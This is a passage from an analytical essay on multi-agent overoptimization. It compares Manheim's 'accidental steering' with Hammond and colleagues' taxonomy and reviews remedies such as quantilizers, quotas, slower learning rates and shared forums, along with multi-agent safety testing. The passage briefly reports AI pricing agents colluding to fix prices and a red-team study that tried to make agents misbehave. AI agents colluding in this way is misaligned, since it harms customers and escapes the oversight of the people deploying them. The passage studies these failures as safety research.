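The same report describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents, each supposed to maximise its own profit, sold goods they had all bought at the same wholesale price. With a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. This is collusion, which also takes several agents, but their metric, profit, kept tracking what they were after, and customers are the ones who lose from such an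 agreement. More knowledge would make it easier for the agents to collude.

### Where the category overlaps with others

Manheim lists overfishing under accidental steering but calls it a "type of coordination failure", and he discusses the overuse of public goods under coordination failure. His list could still be "conceptually complete", as he claims, but its categories overlap. Fishing fleets, for example, can easily misjudge their joint effect and also clash over a stock they could have shared.

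Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call Manheim's paper the most similar to their own. They find overoptimization helpful for understanding some of the risk factors in groups of agents, but say it doesn't neatly capture all of them. They classify failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination occurs among agents with the same goal, conflict among agents with different goals, and collusion where people don't want the agents to cooperate. They also list seven risk factors that can contribute to these failures and are largely independent of the agents' incentives.

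Much of accidental steering falls under what Hammond and colleagues call destabilising dynamics, a risk factor in which systems that adapt to one another produce feedback loops and unpredictable behaviour. It includes distributional shift, where conditions move away from those in which an agent learned. Manheim uses the same term for an effect that several agents' combined influences can cause. Hammond and colleagues link the flash crash to destabilising dynamics and network effects, but don't assign it to any of the three failure modes. They count the depletion of a common natural resource as conflict. Their scheme can thus separate what the fleets want from how the collapse comes about, two questions that Manheim's overfishing example combines.

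But the scheme has no category for a metric that stops tracking its goal. In one experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an older language model, on different rules for letting emergency vehicles pass. One learned to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The case passes all three tests, because the models had the same goal, neither would have failed among its own kind, and full knowledge would have solved the problem. One could also say that obeying the local rule was a metric that had stopped working. But neither model had overoptimized anything, so this is miscoordination and not accidental steering. Failing one of the tests can rule a case out, but a case can pass all three and still not be accidental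 steering.

Whether a failure comes from ignorance or incentives also affects what to expect from more capable agents. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to lessen as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others, but warn that conflict and collusion may get worse. Manheim expects many of his failures to be more problematic for more sophisticated agents, and does not exempt accidental steering. Each expectation is plausible for some cases. A more capable selling program might have detected in 2010 that hardly anyone was keeping the contracts, while a more capable fishing fleet might deplete the stock sooner.

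## What could prevent it, and how far research has got

Researchers designed most remedies for overoptimization with a single agent in mind. When several agents share a system, the right setting for each remedy usually depends on what the other agents do. But in accidental steering, at least one agent has failed to anticipate what the others do.

### Limits on each agent

One approach is to make each agent optimize less hard. A satisficer takes the first action that scores above some fixed value instead of searching for the best one. A quantilizer, a design by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take in its place, ranks them by expected score, and picks at random from, say, the top tenth. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the intuition behind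 both designs is that an agent has to optimize harder to find a harmful way of raising its score than to find the intended one.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, reports that a quantilizer picking from the top tenth of actions is guaranteed to have at most ten times the expected harm of the ordinary distribution. The guarantee holds because no action becomes more than ten times as likely as before.

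The guarantee applies to one quantilizer while everyone else's behaviour stays the same. Suppose three agents in Model 1.2 share a threshold of $T=10$. Ordinarily, each contributes 4 units one time in ten and 1 unit otherwise, so the total passes 10 only when all three contribute 4, which happens once in a thousand rounds. If one agent becomes a quantilizer, it always contributes 4, and the group overshoots once in a hundred rounds, just within Taylor's tenfold limit. If all three become quantilizers, the total is 12 every round, so the overshoot is a thousand times as likely as before, even though each agent stayed within its own limit. MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games, where the factors can multiply from round to round in the same way.

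A fixed cap has a similar weakness, because nobody can tell whether it is low enough without knowing the number of agents. If the cap is 3.2 units instead of 4, three agents reach a total of 9.6 and are safe, but four reach 12.8. Manheim holds that satisficing can prevent accidental overoptimization but is not effective against "systemic failures due to agent interaction". He doesn't argue the point at length, and it is a little too strong, since the lower cap keeps the system safe with three agents instead of two. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves that an imperfect proxy can still be useful to a sufficiently limited agent, but that proof also concerns an agent acting alone.

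Manheim mentions formal safety guarantees as another way to limit optimization. His example is a model of safe driving for self-driving cars, which is possible because the physics of avoiding collisions is well understood. Although he doesn't discuss this, a car can also keep a safe distance from its neighbours without knowing how many others are on the road. A fishing boat can't follow a similar rule based only on nearby boats if a catch hundreds of miles away depletes the stock as much as one nearby.

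He also suggests giving agents built-in failsafes, but these can cause harm too. In the flash crash, many firms' trading systems paused automatically as a failsafe, and the withdrawals that followed left some shares with almost no buyers.

### Limits on the total

Someone who knows both the threshold $T$ and the number of agents $n$ can give each agent a quota of $T/n$. For three agents and a threshold of 10, that is 3.33 units each. If a fourth agent joins with the same quota, the total is 13.3. If the quota allows for four agents and only three take part, they stop at 7.5 and forgo a quarter of the possible benefit. An error in $T$ causes similar problems. If the threshold is really 9, three agents with quotas of 3.33 exceed it even though the number of agents was right.

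The agents also have to keep to their quotas. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that doing so can depend heavily on knowing the threshold. Their players had to contribute enough to avert a loss, whereas Manheim's agents have to avoid doing too much, but the tasks are alike if a contribution stands for a cut in emissions.

The experiment involved 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and contribute them to the group. Every chip contributed paid each member €0.05. If the group contributed fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost a further sum. Beforehand, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding. Ten groups played each version.

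| Threshold (chips) | Loss per member | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the threshold was ruinous because it gave each student a reason to contribute less, whereas uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. Suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and all ten students contribute 20 chips each, so the group is safe. A student who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 but gives up €0.05 of the shared benefit. It also raises the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which costs the student €0.15 on average. The student therefore gains €0.80 on average, while the other nine lose €1.80 between them.

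This is a conflict of interest, and it would remain even if every student knew what the others would do. If all ten shared one payoff, as in Model 1.2, nobody would want to hold back the chip. The experiment therefore shows that quotas are fragile when interests partly conflict and the threshold is uncertain, but we can conclude much less from it about agents that share a goal.

The same calculation predicts how much uncertainty is too much. If the possible thresholds span $w$ chips, holding one back costs the student $0.05+15/w$ euros, which is less than the €1 saved whenever $w$ is above about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges on both sides of this line. With a threshold between 145 and 155, four of ten groups contributed enough to be certain of avoiding the loss, and the other six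 had at least a 30% chance. With a threshold between 140 and 160, no group avoided it. Better measurement of a threshold may thus achieve little until it is quite precise. (The paper also reports results for 150 and for 100 to 200, but they match the 2012 figures and probably come from the same groups.)

Even so, people seem to cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Where the threshold can't be located precisely, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives instead. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, did this by restricting trade with countries that hadn't joined.

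### Slower adaptation

Agents that can see some of their joint effect may avoid overshooting by adjusting gradually. The three agents alternated between totals of 0 and 30 because each tried to close the whole gap to the threshold by itself. If each closes a quarter of the gap, the three together close three quarters of it, and the total settles at 10. Nine agents following the same rule would overshoot by more each time.

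Researchers study this kind of feedback under the name performative prediction. A prediction is performative if making it changes what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a navigation system that directs so many drivers to the fastest road that the road becomes congested. The developer can retrain the system on the new traffic, but the retrained system changes the traffic again. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces.

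Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, extend this to several agents that all predict the same outcome. In their model, the outcome $y$ depends on a list of features $x$ and on every agent's predictions:

$$y=\Big\langle \theta^0-\sum_i\lambda_i\theta^i,\;x\Big\rangle+\text{noise}$$

The angle brackets stand for a weighted sum of the features. Agent $i$ predicts with the weights $\theta^i$, and $\lambda_i$ is its influence, which for a hedge fund might be its capital. The more weight the agents put on a feature, the less that feature adds to the outcome, much as a road gets slower when more apps recommend it. In each round, every agent uses the data that the previous models produced to move its weights in the direction that would have reduced its error. The learning rate, $\eta$, determines how far it moves.

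In their simulated example there are two features. If all agents start with the same weight $p$ on the first feature, and $L$ is the sum of their influences, then

$$p_{t+1}=\frac{p_t}{p_t+(1-p_t)\,e^{20\eta(1+L)(p_t-0.7)}}$$

The stable weight is 0.7, which also minimises the agents' total error. The formula always moves $p$ in the direction of 0.7, by an amount that depends on $\eta(1+L)$. With $\eta=0.05$, $L=14$ and a starting weight of 0.2, the next four weights are roughly 0.998, 0.84, 0.39 and 0.98, and the weight never settles.

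Piliouras and Yu prove that if the agents' influences are fixed, then under some technical conditions a small enough learning rate always brings the agents to the stable point. But they also prove that in the version with two features and a common learning rate, any fixed rate leads to chaos once the total influence is large enough. Chaos in this formal sense means, among other things, that some starting points have paths that keep coming arbitrarily close together and then separating again.

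The formula also gives the point at which the example becomes unstable. Near 0.7, each round multiplies the remaining error by $1-4.2\,\eta(1+L)$, so the error shrinks only if $\eta(1+L)$ is below about 0.476. At a learning rate of 0.05, eight agents with an influence of 1 each will settle, but nine won't. Halving the rate raises the limit to eighteen agents. A lower learning rate therefore helps, but an agent can't tell how low to set it without knowing the total influence of all the others.

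Manheim's models have a cliff but no passage of time, whereas in this failure the outcome changes in proportion to the agents' weights and the trouble comes from how fast they react. Slowing down would not help the agents in Model 1.2, who see only their own variables and would just reach 12 later. A single agent with enough influence can also cause the chaos, but with many small agents, nobody may notice that the total influence has grown too large.

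Other research on several agents has mostly established when retraining is safe. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, study players who each have their own data, which everyone's models affect. They prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable equilibrium under fairly mild assumptions. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, work out how to put confidence intervals around the models that such retraining produces, provided that

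$$\sum_i\left(\frac{\beta_i\varepsilon_i}{\alpha}\right)^2<1$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ measures how strongly player $i$'s data react to the deployed models, $\beta_i$ how smoothly its loss varies, and $\alpha$ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If the ratio in brackets is 0.3 for every player, the condition holds for at most eleven players. Twelve might still settle, since the condition is sufficient but has not been shown to be necessary. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends a weaker kind of stability to several players. This kind of stability applies to the whole history of models they have deployed, and requires only that no player could have lowered its average loss by switching to a different model.

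None of these results guarantees a good outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability and optimality are unrelated in general, so several navigation apps could settle into accurately predicting a traffic jam that they cause. The evidence is also almost entirely mathematical or simulated. According to the survey, no known dataset records how a real environment responded to a series of deployed models.

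### Shared information

The most direct remedy is to tell the agents about one another. For the kind of failure that flooded its job queue, Anthropic suggests something like a central forum where agents can agree on practices and protocols. It says success would depend on the agents' instructions and motivations, and on the underlying model's tendency to collaborate.

A forum helps only if agents post what the others don't know. Anthropic tested this by dividing facts among groups of four agents who had to choose between two options. The facts that all four shared favoured the worse option, while facts that only one agent held showed that the other was better. After a discussion, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups using other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. In Model 1.2, each agent's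 own contribution is such a private fact, so a forum could leave the agents nearly as ignorant as before.

Being able to communicate doesn't necessarily make agents divide up the work either. When Anthropic asked a group of agents that could communicate to each build something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. This also casts some doubt on Manheim's expectation that agents will seek out factors nobody else is manipulating, since agents built on the same model may manipulate the same factor instead.

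A forum can also make collusion easier, as the private channel did in Anthropic's pricing game. A compromise might be to publish the total of all agents' actions but keep the individual figures secret. Agents in Model 1.2 need only the total to stop at the threshold, and it is less useful for checking whether a particular rival has kept to a price agreement. But this gives little protection with only two agents, since each can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's.

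### Testing groups of agents

Developers can't find accidental steering by testing agents one at a time, because it doesn't happen when an agent acts alone. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues more generally that safety properties often don't carry over from agents to groups. A group may lack a safety property that every member has, or be capable of something dangerous that no member could do alone.

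He finds very few tests of groups in system cards, the documents in which developers report a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 contains some basic multi-agent capability tests. The only other multi-agent evaluation he finds in any system card is Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses.

Researchers outside the developers' testing teams have begun to study groups of agents, but they mostly look for other failures. *HARP* (2026) measures how far harm spreads through a system of agents by dividing the harm to the whole system by the harm at the point where the trouble began. This suits cases where one agent is compromised, but in accidental steering there may be no harm at any single point, so the denominator would be zero. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two kinds of failure among agents under a single organisation's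 control: miscoordination, such as a misread message, and the spread of an error or malicious instruction from agent to agent. Neither easily fits a case where three agents each correctly add 4 units.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real conditions. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make AI agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, persistent memory and control of their own virtual machines. In one case, two agents concluded that a suspicious email was fraudulent, and each took the other's agreement as confirmation. They were right, but both had relied on the same Discord account, which the email claimed an attacker had taken over, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it appeared. Neither agent had pushed a metric too far, however. Manheim is a co-author, but the paper's discussion cites him for later work with Homewood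 on human oversight, not for accidental steering.

Later research has drawn more on Manheim's single-agent work than on his multi-agent work. For example, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites Manheim and Garrabrant for its definition of overoptimization. Hammond and colleagues discuss the multi-agent paper but sort failures by other criteria.

There seems to be no published experiment on accidental steering itself, although one may exist under another name. Such an experiment would need a shared environment, a separate metric for each agent, and a goal that the experimenters measure independently. They would run each agent alone to check that its metric tracks the goal, then run them all together to see whether performance on the goal falls while the metrics hold steady or rise. In a third run, they would tell the agents about one another. If the failure persisted,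 the agents' incentives or their inability to coordinate would be a better explanation than their ignorance of one another. Anthropic's job queue could serve as the environment if the experimenters also counted how many jobs the system accepts without the flood.

A version with people would be cheaper. It could use Ahsanuzzaman and colleagues' token game with only two changes. Every player would receive an equal share of the group's earnings, and some groups would not know how many players they had. Players would then have no private gain from overclaiming, so the main explanations for any overshoot would be ignorance and poor coordination. Comparing these groups with groups that knew their size would help separate the two.
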